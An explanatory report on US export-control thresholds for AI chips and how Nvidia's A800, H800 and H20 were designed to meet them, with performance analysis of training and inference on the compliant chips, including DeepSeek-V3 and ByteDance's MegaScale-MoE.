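# AI chips built to meet US export limits: what was cut, what was kept, and how useful they remain

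## What the export limits measure and what an AI chip's speed depends on

Companies train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which are chips that carry out very many multiplications at once. The US company Nvidia dominates their design, and its H100, from the 2022 generation, became the usual standard of comparison for other chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to ship the fastest of these chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, decides which chips need a licence by comparing a few hardware figures with fixed thresholds.

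Nvidia and its rivals AMD and Intel responded with chips for China that fall just below those thresholds. A compliant chip is one that its maker designed or altered to fall under the thresholds in force at its launch. An uncapped chip is the full-performance product from which a compliant chip derives. Nvidia's H800 and H20, for example, both derive from the H100. How useful a compliant chip remains depends on what its maker gave up to meet the limits, and so on which figures the bureau counts and which figures determine the speed of real AI work.

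### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the first thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued on 7 October 2022. It justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions at once. The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so a chip that needed a licence was usually not sold there.

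To be restricted, a chip had to meet several conditions, one of which was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), summed over all its inputs and outputs in both directions. The bureau excluded traffic to "volatile memories", meaning the chip's own working memory, so the figure measures how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, not how fast it reads its memory. The condition also covered any chip "programmable to have" such a rate, so a maker could not comply by turning links off in software if a buyer could turn them on again.

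The other condition was an arithmetic speed threshold of 4,800. The bureau calculated a chip's score by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches the threshold at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length makes the two rates comparable, since hardware commonly completes half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long.

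A chip needed a licence under this entry only if it met both conditions. A chip with links of 599 GB/s needed none, however fast its arithmetic, and neither did a chip with very fast links and a compute score of 4,799.

### Total processing performance

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the compute measure its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tighter definition:

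TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). It counts as two operations on data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip supports several number formats, the bureau uses the one that gives the highest TPP, and it relies on the highest rate the manufacturer claims.

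The unit is the multiply-accumulate because that is the operation AI chips mostly perform. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI work is mostly matrix multiplication, and that since 2017 Nvidia has built special circuits for it, called tensor cores. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in a single operation, which took 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle.

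For the H100, Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, a study of how to tune the running of language models, gives a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

This is about 3.3 times the threshold of 4,800. The result is the same at 16 bits because the H100 performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

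The 1,979 figure is dense, meaning that it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Both the 2022 and the 2023 rule use only dense values. Nvidia advertises twice as much for the H100, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, because its tensor cores have been able to skip some zeros in matrices since 2020. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring values. Skipping them nominally doubles the hardware's speed, but a model gets that speed only if someone has first set half its values to zero in the right pattern.

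In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined an operation's bit length as the length of its longest input or output, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers into a wider result could be scored at the wider length. Commenters complained that the notes allowed more than one way of calculating the score. Since 2023, only the inputs to the multiplication have counted.

### Performance density and the October 2023 bands

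The larger change in 2023 was that the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link threshold. It announced in its summary that it had removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. Its reason was that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the removed parameter. In one reply to commenters, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the control text does not contain one.

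In place of the link threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure built from the first:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The applicable area includes every logic die (one that computes rather than stores data) made with non-planar transistors, which have a raised, three-dimensional channel and are now used in all leading-edge processors. Memory stacks and logic dies made with older, planar processes do not count, so a maker cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older dies. The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19.4.

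The bureau's stated purpose was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. Suppose a designer splits the H100's arithmetic evenly among four smaller chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but still needs a licence because the arithmetic is packed as tightly as before and the density stays at 19.4. If the designer splits it among ten, each has a TPP of 1,583 and falls outside the limits, because every band starts at 1,600 or higher.

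The bands for chips designed or marketed for data centres are these:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to the bureau |

Advance notice is a lighter procedure. The exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to review the sale and can refuse it. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside all four bands if their TPP is under 4,800. If their TPP is 4,800 or more, they too can go through the notice procedure.

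The table shows the limits a data-centre chip must meet if its maker wants to avoid all paperwork. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 can have any density. Between 1,600 and 2,400, the density must stay under 3.2. For a given TPP, a larger die has a lower density, so this limit sets a minimum size. A chip with a TPP just short of 2,400 needs a die larger than about 750 mm². Between 2,400 and 4,800, the density must stay under 1.6. A chip at the top of that range would need about 3,000 mm² of silicon, more than three and a half times the area of the H100, which a maker could reach only by joining several dies in one package.

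### The four resources of an AI chip

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate when its arithmetic units are always busy, but in practice they often have to wait for data from memory or from another chip. Four quantities determine how quickly a chip finishes a job.

Compute is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, which for the H100 is 1,979 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits. Memory capacity is how many bytes the chip's attached memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read from or write to it. According to Liu, the H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can move 3.35 terabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia rates the H100's NVLink connections, which join the GPUs inside a server, at 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s in each direction. Connections between servers are much slower.

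The type of memory accounts for much of the difference between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues distinguish high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide interface to the processor, from the slower and cheaper graphics memory (GDDR) found on desktop and workstation cards. Nvidia has used HBM in data-centre GPUs since 2016, though not in all of them.

### Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point

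Whether compute or memory bandwidth holds a task back depends on the task as well as the chip. Suppose a task needs F operations and moves M bytes to or from memory. On a chip with peak compute P and memory bandwidth B, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the memory traffic at least M/B seconds. A chip can do both at once, so in the best case the slower of the two sets the total time. They take equally long when

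F/M = P/B.

The left side, operations per byte, is the arithmetic intensity of the task. The right side is the ridge point of the chip. For the H100 at 8 bits it is

1,979 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 590 operations per byte.

At 16 bits, the peak and the ridge point both halve, which puts the ridge point at about 295. A task with an intensity above the ridge point can in principle keep the arithmetic units fully busy, and more memory bandwidth will not speed it up. A task below the ridge point can run no faster than its intensity times the memory bandwidth, even if the chip has more compute.

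Ridge points have tended to rise with each generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit dense compute of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. A task of a given intensity is therefore more likely to be limited by memory bandwidth on a newer chip.

### Prefill and decode

A language model runs in two stages with very different intensities. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu describes prefill as usually compute-bound and decode as usually bandwidth-bound at realistic loads.

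A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each, fills 70 GB and just fits on one H100. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 140 billion in total. A prompt of 4,000 tokens therefore requires 560 trillion operations, which take 0.28 seconds at peak speed. The chip has to read the parameters from memory only once for the entire prompt, which takes 0.02 seconds. The intensity is around 8,000 operations per byte, far above 590, so the speed of processing the prompt is limited by compute rather than memory bandwidth.

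In decode with a single user, the intensity is 2, because the same chip must read all 70 GB again for every new token. Each read takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 48 tokens per second and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators raise the intensity by batching, which means serving many users in the same step so that the chip reads the parameters only once for all of them. With 10 users the intensity is 20, and by this calculation it would take about 295 users to reach the H100's ridge point. The chip runs out of memory well before that, because for each conversation it keeps a KV cache, stored data about all earlier tokens, which it rereads for every new one. If the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation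 takes up 2.6 GB. The H100 has 10 GB left after storing the parameters, which is enough for three such conversations.

Memory capacity therefore limits the batch size, which in turn limits the intensity. Even with unlimited capacity, the intensity would level off, because users share the parameters but each needs a separate cache. Each extra user adds 140 billion operations and another 2.6 GB to read, or about 53 operations per byte, and slightly more if the arithmetic on the cache is included.

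Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This reduces arithmetic much more than memory traffic, because different users' tokens use different experts. Liu gives the expected share of experts used by a batch of B tokens as 1 − (1 − k/E)^B, where the model picks k of E experts per token. With 8 of 256 experts per token and a batch of 64, each token uses 3 percent of the experts, but the whole batch uses 87 percent.

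Liu calculates that decode has an intensity of about 11 operations per byte at that batch size for a 671-billion-parameter model of this kind, patterned on DeepSeek-V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A chip with a ridge point of 590 that used 80 percent of its memory bandwidth would then use about 1.5 percent of its peak compute, so low compute use during decode is not a sign of bad software.

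Interconnect bandwidth affects speed once a model no longer fits on one chip. The 671-billion-parameter model needs 671 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, which is more than the eight H100s in a standard server hold together. A common way to spread a model across chips is to give each chip a slice of every layer. The chips must then combine their partial results twice per layer. Each time, with n chips in a ring, every chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the result.

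Link bandwidth matters most when many tokens are processed together. In the 70-billion-parameter example, if the result for one token is 8,192 two-byte numbers and eight H100s share the work, each chip sends about 4.6 megabytes per token over the 80 layers. In decode for one user, sending this data takes a hundredth of a millisecond, and most of the communication time is the fixed delay of starting 160 separate exchanges. In prefill of the 4,000-token prompt, each chip sends 18 GB, which takes about 40 milliseconds, slightly longer than its 35 milliseconds of arithmetic.

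### Large training runs

Training is limited by compute throughout, as prefill is, because each time the chip reads the parameters, it uses them for thousands of tokens, which makes intensity high. Each training step processes millions of tokens, and each token takes roughly six operations per parameter: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Memory capacity determines how many chips a training run has to spread the model over. In a widely used recipe, each parameter takes 16 bytes during training: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and twelve for a high-precision copy and two running averages. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB, the memory of fourteen H100s, before counting intermediate results.

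Real training runs use thousands of chips, with many copies of the model working on different text. After each step the copies must add up their gradients, which are 140 GB here, and if they pass the data around a ring, each copy sends nearly twice that amount. Much of this traffic goes over the slower links between servers, on top of the layer-by-layer exchanges inside each server. Large training runs therefore depend on interconnect far more than a model running on a single chip does. How much a slower link delays training depends on scheduling, because engineers try to send data while the chips are calculating. The link lengthens a step only when the exchange takes longer than the calculations it overlaps with.

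### Which resources each version of the limits counted

Against these four resources, the two tests compare as follows.

| Resource | H100 | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,979 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits | Counted | Counted, in total and per mm² of die |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB/s (NVLink) | Counted | Not counted |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | Not counted | Not counted |
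| Memory capacity | 80 GB | Not counted | Not counted |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) first controlled memory in December 2024, when it added a separate entry for HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the full chip entry two months later and left the four bands of 2023 unchanged. The HBM entry exempted memory that shares a package with a processor, as long as processing is the package's main function. Chinese firms could therefore no longer freely buy HBM stacks to put beside their own processors, but the HBM on a finished compliant chip still did not count toward the limits.

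The US government added bandwidth to its tests for finished chips only later. It introduced bandwidth criteria in April 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s.

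## A800 and H800: full compute with slower links between chips

The October 2022 test restricted only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links, so Nvidia could keep selling its best processors in China at full arithmetic speed if it slowed their links. It did this first with the A800, based on its leading data-centre chip of 2020, the A100, and then with the H800.

### What Nvidia cut

Nvidia confirmed the A800 a month after the rule came out. A spokesperson told Euronews (2022) that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", so buyers could not restore the lost speed in software. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide, lists the same compute, memory capacity and memory bandwidth for the A800 as Nvidia's data sheet lists for the 80 GB A100. The difference is in NVLink bandwidth, which drops from 600 GB/s to 400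 GB/s.

The H800 followed in March 2023. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* lists two differences from the H100: NVLink speed and 64-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek's engineers describe the hardware they used, reports that NVLink again dropped to 400 GB/s, this time from 900 GB/s.

| Server version | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
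|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Compute score (threshold: 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| NVLink GB/s per 16-bit TFLOP/s | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| TFLOP/s at 64 bits | 9.7 | 9.7 | 34 | about 1 |

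For the H100, slowing the links was a much smaller sacrifice than cutting compute, which would have required Nvidia to disable about 70 percent of the chip's arithmetic. The choice was closer for the A100, which exceeds the compute threshold by only 4 percent. Nvidia could have trimmed its compute slightly and left the links at full speed.

NVLink had to fall well below 600 GB/s because the Bureau of Industry and Security added up the bandwidth of all of a chip's connections. These include PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, which adds 64 GB/s on the A100 and 128 GB/s on the H100.

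The loss of 64-bit arithmetic matters for physical simulations, which need the precision, but hardly for language models, which developers train mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia has given 64-bit units less priority over the years. The A800 passed the chip test with its full 64-bit speed, so the test does not explain this cut. A likelier reason is a separate part of the October 2022 rules that restricted sales for supercomputers and defined a supercomputer partly by its total 64-bit speed.

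A fixed limit on link speed becomes more restrictive with each generation of chips, because compute keeps growing. Per unit of compute, the A800 has two thirds of the A100's link speed, while the H800 has 44 percent of the H100's and about a fifth of the A100's. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told reporters that the gap between the Chinese and the unrestricted market would "grow quickly over time", according to the Taipei Times (2023). Still, the H800 compared well with what Chinese chipmakers could offer. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a link speed of 392 GB/s for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has well under half the H800's compute.

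### Which ways of splitting a model need fast links

The cap affects traffic between GPUs in the same server. Between servers, data travel over a network, often InfiniBand, at about 50 GB/s in each direction per GPU for both typical H800 and H100 servers. The H800's 400 GB/s NVLink speed is the sum of both directions, so each GPU can send at most 200 GB/s to other GPUs in its server, four times the network speed. An H100 can send 450 GB/s, nine times the network speed.

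Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across chips, slows down the most. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, a 4,000-token prompt took 35 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 40 milliseconds of NVLink traffic. On eight H800s, the arithmetic takes just as long, but the traffic takes 92 milliseconds. Even if arithmetic and traffic overlapped completely, the prompt would take more than twice as long as on H100s. Using more chips makes the imbalance worse, because each chip does less arithmetic but sends nearly the same amount of data.

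The slower links barely affect the same model's speed in decode. For a single user, they add about 0.01 milliseconds per token, while the eight chips take more than 2.5 milliseconds to read their share of the parameters from memory.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers instead. A chip then sends data only when a token leaves its last layer, so in this example it sends 16 kilobytes per token rather than 4.6 megabytes. Engineers can run the pipeline over the slower network between servers, where the NVLink cap has no effect. The cap also has little effect on data parallelism, which uses many copies of the model, because most of the gradient traffic passes between servers.

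Mixture-of-experts models can also be divided by expert parallelism. Each chip holds some of the experts whole, and the chips send each token to its experts and then send the results back. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a training system of this kind in *MegaScale-MoE*, built at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They calculate that expert parallelism sends k/n times as much data as tensor parallelism, where k is the number of experts per token and n the number of chips, so three experts per token and eight chips give three eighths as much. For the attention part of each layer, which relates tokens to one another, they divide the text rather than the parameters among the chips, which they estimate cuts the communication time to about a quarter.

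### Compute time against communication time

Jin and colleagues derive a ratio that shows whether the chips can send the remaining traffic while they calculate. An expert in their model consists of three matrices, each with one side as long as the model's hidden size h (the number of values that represent a token) and the other as long as the expert's width w. If T tokens each go to k experts and n chips share the work evenly, then each chip has to

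- perform 6 × k × T × h × w / n operations, which is three matrices at two operations per multiply-add
- send about 4 × k × T × h / n bytes, which is one trip to the expert and one back at two bytes per value.

Dividing the operations by peak compute and the bytes by bandwidth gives two times, and their ratio is

R = compute time ÷ communication time ≈ 3/2 × w × bandwidth ÷ peak compute.

The number of experts, the number of chips and the hidden size all cancel out. If R is above 1, the chips can in principle transfer all the data while they compute, but if it is below 1, they have to wait for transfers to finish.

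The bandwidth in this formula must be the one-way figure, because a chip sends and receives at the same time. Jin and colleagues list the H800's two-way total of 400 GB/s in their chip specifications, but their worked example for the H100 uses the one-way figure of 450 GB/s. The H800's one-way bandwidth is 200 GB/s. The ratios for three models at 989 TFLOP/s are as follows.

| Model | Expert width | R on the H100 | R on the H800 |
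|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model | 14,336 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | 6,400 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The break-even width is about 1,470 on the H100 and 3,300 on the H800. Models with wide experts stay above it on both chips, so the cap need not slow them. A model with experts as narrow as DeepSeek-V3's could hide its traffic on an H100 but not on an H800. Using the two-way figure of 400 would put its ratio on the H800 at 1.2 and wrongly suggest that there is no problem. These values assume peak speed. In practice, the arithmetic and the links both run slower than their ratings, and the two shortfalls shift the ratio in opposite directions.

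### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. The company divided the layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Much of the data sent to and from the experts therefore crossed InfiniBand, which is slower than even the capped NVLink. DeepSeek put the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so if the GPUs had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

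DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the limited NVLink bandwidth. Keeping layers whole left each GPU with more to store, so the engineers had to save memory in other ways. They stored some intermediate results as 8-bit numbers, recalculated others when needed, and kept the optimiser's two running averages at 16 bits instead of 32. For serving the finished model, where response time matters more, DeepSeek did split the attention layers, but only across four GPUs.

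DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts, and if these were in eight different servers, a GPU would have to send the token over the network eight times. With the limit, the GPU sends the token at most four times, once to each server, and NVLink carries copies from there to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

NVLink reached about 160 GB/s in practice, 3.2 times the speed of the InfiniBand network between servers. It could therefore deliver 3.2 copies of a token inside a server in the time the network took to bring in one. DeepSeek-V3 needs only two copies per server when a token uses all four servers, so the capped NVLink had capacity to spare and the network was the bottleneck. An H100 cluster with the same network would have had the same bottleneck, so the routing rule was a response to InfiniBand more than to the export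 limits.

To keep GPUs from waiting on this traffic, DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe. It pairs a forward pass (computing predictions) on one batch of text with a backward pass (computing gradients) on another, so that a GPU can calculate for one batch while the other batch's tokens are in transit. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle time while it fills and empties, but the GPUs have to hold two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek also halved the outgoing traffic by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, though the results still returned at 16 bits. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step takes 19.9 seconds, of which the GPUs spend 14 in the overlapped phase and about two idle in the pipeline.

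This overlap uses up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, or 15 percent, for communication. Those 20 passed data between InfiniBand and NVLink and added up the results returned by the experts, while their tensor cores sat idle. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for this work. Slower NVLink does not account for all of the 15 percent, since GPUs in an H100 cluster would also have to pass tokens between the two networks.

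| Stage of training | H800 GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

Pretraining comes to 54 days on 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek's often-quoted cost of $5.576 million is the total number of GPU-hours used for training multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

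Zhao and colleagues report a throughput of 272.8 billion tokens per day, which also works out to 54 days. They report a model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak compute that goes into useful model arithmetic, of 43.7 percent, or 38.9 percent counting only the half of the attention arithmetic that the model needs. Both percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. They therefore overstate its efficiency relative to a run done entirely at 16 bits.

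NVLink matters even less when DeepSeek serves the model, because the GPUs exchange tokens directly over InfiniBand during decode. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 50 GB/s network alone limits output to about 67 tokens per second for each user. This limit would also be the same with H100s.

### ByteDance's large runs

Jin and colleagues measured MegaScale-MoE on up to 1,440 H800s, using a 352-billion-parameter model with 32 experts per layer, three of which are used for each token. They compared it with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used open-source training framework, which they ran with tensor parallelism inside each server.

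| H800s | MegaScale-MoE, tokens per second | Megatron-LM, tokens per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 272,900 | 151,100 | 1.81× |
| 720 | 740,100 | 430,500 | 1.72× |
| 1,440 | 1,407,700 | 746,600 | 1.88× |

At the largest size, a trillion tokens would take 8.2 days with MegaScale-MoE and 15.5 with Megatron-LM.

MegaScale-MoE's utilisation fell from 32.5 percent on 240 GPUs to 27.9 percent on 1,440, probably because of the fixed batch size rather than the slower links. Jin and colleagues kept the batch at 720 sequences of text in all of these runs. Each pipeline occupies 120 GPUs, so it had 360 sequences to process in the smallest run and only 60 in the largest, where it spent a larger share of its time filling and emptying. When they instead increased the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs, throughput rose almost as fast as the GPU count, which went from 480 to 1,440.

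The speedup over Megatron-LM has several sources. ByteDance's way of dividing the model raised utilisation by 15 to 33 percent over tensor parallelism across six models, in a test on a single server of eight H800s with its other improvements switched off. Some of that gain came from lower traffic and the rest from keeping experts whole, because GPUs multiply large matrices more efficiently than thin slices. Overlapping data transfer more finely with calculation shortened each training step by a further 7 to 13 percent.

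### What the slower links cost

Before anyone had published results from large training runs on the H800, industry experts said the chip would take 10 to 30 percent longer than the H100 on some AI tasks, according to the Taipei Times. Naveen Rao, who ran MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train models on limited hardware, gave the same range and expected programmers to find ways around the problem. One unnamed industry source thought Alibaba or Baidu could afford to use a chip that took twice as long, even if a training run cost $20 million instead of $10 million.

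These were forecasts, and there is no clean measurement to check them against. Neither DeepSeek nor ByteDance published results for the same model and software on H100s, and ByteDance's comparison of GPU types covers the A100 and the later H20 instead.

ByteDance's figures allow a rough upper estimate. Before the improvements, communication took up 32 percent of training time for one of its internal models on GPUs of the H100's generation. If these were H800s and all the traffic went over NVLink, full-speed links would have cut communication to 14 percent of the original training time, and the H800 would have needed about 22 percent more time than the H100. The true difference was probably smaller, because some of the traffic goes over the network between servers, which the cap did not slow. Overlapping communication with computation reduces the difference further, and for models with wide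 experts it could remove nearly all of it.

The engineering effort is easier to document. DeepSeek wrote its own pipeline schedule and communication code, including customised low-level GPU instructions. ByteDance's engineers ordered the operations by hand and chose how many processor blocks to reserve for communication. Most of this work would also speed up training on H100s, where the network between servers is no faster, so not all of it can be attributed to the export limits. The slower links mainly made the work more urgent, and they made narrow experts and tensor parallelism less attractive. Companies that relied on standard software with tensor parallelism probably lost the most.

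Buyers still got much faster systems than they had before. Tencent estimated that H800s would cut training time for its largest model from 11 days to four. DeepSeek may have been limited more by the number of chips than by the speed of the links between them. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

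In October 2023, the US government moved to end the practice of giving a chip what Fortune (2023) called "a clever tweak" and then a new name. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed threshold, so the A800 and H800 needed a licence because of their compute alone.

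## How the H20 was cut: less compute on a full-size chip with more memory

Slower links no longer kept a chip under the limits, so Nvidia cut compute instead in its next chip for China, the H20. The H20 has 85 percent less compute than the H100, but it has more memory and its links run at full speed. Within a month of the October 2023 rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the chip in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* and judged that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and performance density.

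### Fitting the chip to the bands

Most public figures for the H20 come from users and the press. A prospective buyer who posted on Nvidia's developer forum as 12150073, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, could not find an official data sheet, and the reply suggested asking the sales team. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how the Chinese payments company Ant Group runs models on H20s. They list 296 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 148 at 16 bits, which give the same score:

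TPP = 296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

This is 98.7 percent of the 2,400 at which the next band begins. The density depends on the die. According to Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, Nvidia cut the H20 down from GH100 silicon, the same die as in the H100. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives that die's area as 814 mm², so:

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

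At the H20's total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, the limit on performance density (TPP divided by die area in mm²) is 3.2. If Nvidia had put the same compute on a die smaller than 740 mm² (2,368 ÷ 3.2), it would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security of each sale. At 400 mm² or less, it would have needed a licence.

Taken together, the bands set a ceiling on TPP that rises with die area:

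| Applicable die area | Highest TPP for a data-centre chip without a licence or notice |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 mm² | Just under 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 mm² | Just under 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1,500 mm² | Just under 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 mm² | Just under 1.6 × area |
| Over 3,000 mm² | Just under 4,800 |

Chipmaking tools cannot print a single die much larger than the H100's, so the practical ceiling for a single-die chip is 2,400. A maker can reach it only with a die of nearly the maximum size.

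### Why idle silicon helps a chip comply

The bureau's measure of die area makes no exception for circuits that the maker has switched off. The H100 and H20 both use the GH100 die, which has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the arithmetic units. The H100 uses 132 of them and the H20 only 78, so 66 of the H20's blocks add area but no compute.

If Nvidia had redrawn the chip without those 66 blocks, it could have removed at most 74 mm², or about 1.1 mm² per block, before the density reached 3.2. At that size, all 144 blocks would fill only a fifth of the die, but they actually take up considerably more. A redrawn H20 would therefore almost certainly have been too dense. A side effect of the density limit is that a chip can comply because part of its die is unused.

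Reusing the die also saved time. Patel and colleagues reported on 9 November 2023 that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month. Tom's Hardware puts the production cycle for a processor of this class at about three months, before packaging. Nvidia may have had some warning, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had discussed the new parameters with its industry advisory committees. Even so, designing a new die would have taken far longer.

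### Two separate cuts in compute

The number of active blocks first became public in the database of Geekbench, a general-purpose speed test. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed it with a tool that reads each block's hardware counters separately. In one test, a task was split into 128 pieces, and 50 blocks each did about twice as much work as each of the other 28, as expected if the 50 took two pieces each and the 28 took one.

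The H20 has 78 blocks to the H100's 132, or 59 percent as many. It keeps roughly that share of the H100's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but far less in the matrix arithmetic that tensor cores perform.

| Peak dense TFLOP/s | H100 | H20 | H20 as share of H100 | Share per active block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, 8-bit | 1,979 | 296 | 15% | 25% |
| Tensor cores, 16-bit | 989 | 148 | 15% | 25% |
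| Ordinary units, 32-bit | 67 | 44 | 66% | 111% |
| Ordinary units, 64-bit | 34 | 1 | 3% | 5% |

Nvidia must therefore have made a second cut, which reduced the tensor rate of each remaining block to about a quarter:

78/132 × 1/4 ≈ 0.15

A slower clock does not explain the H20's lower compute. Wang and colleagues report that the H20 runs at 1,979 MHz by default, and *GBEES-GPU* (2025), a study that used an H100 for a physics calculation, lists 1,980 MHz for that chip. A slower clock would also have slowed the ordinary units, but the 32-bit figure of 44 teraflops is slightly higher than the 40 or so that 78 blocks would reach at the H100's rate per block. Nvidia may have calculated that figure on a different assumption.

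The lower tensor rate also limits the H20's performance in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the tensor cores limited the speed of attention in decode on an H20, even though memory is often the bottleneck in this task. The tensor cores ran at about 88 percent of their rated 16-bit peak during the calculation steps. Switching the calculation to 8-bit numbers, which the tensor cores process twice as fast, cut the running time by 38 percent.

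The two cuts put the H20 just under the TPP limit of 2,400. At the reduced rate, each block adds about 30.4 to the TPP, so 79 blocks would come to 2,398 and 80 to 2,429. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H20, group their blocks in pairs, so the most that fit under the limit is 78. Nvidia probably chose the quarter rate first and then kept as many blocks as the limit allowed.

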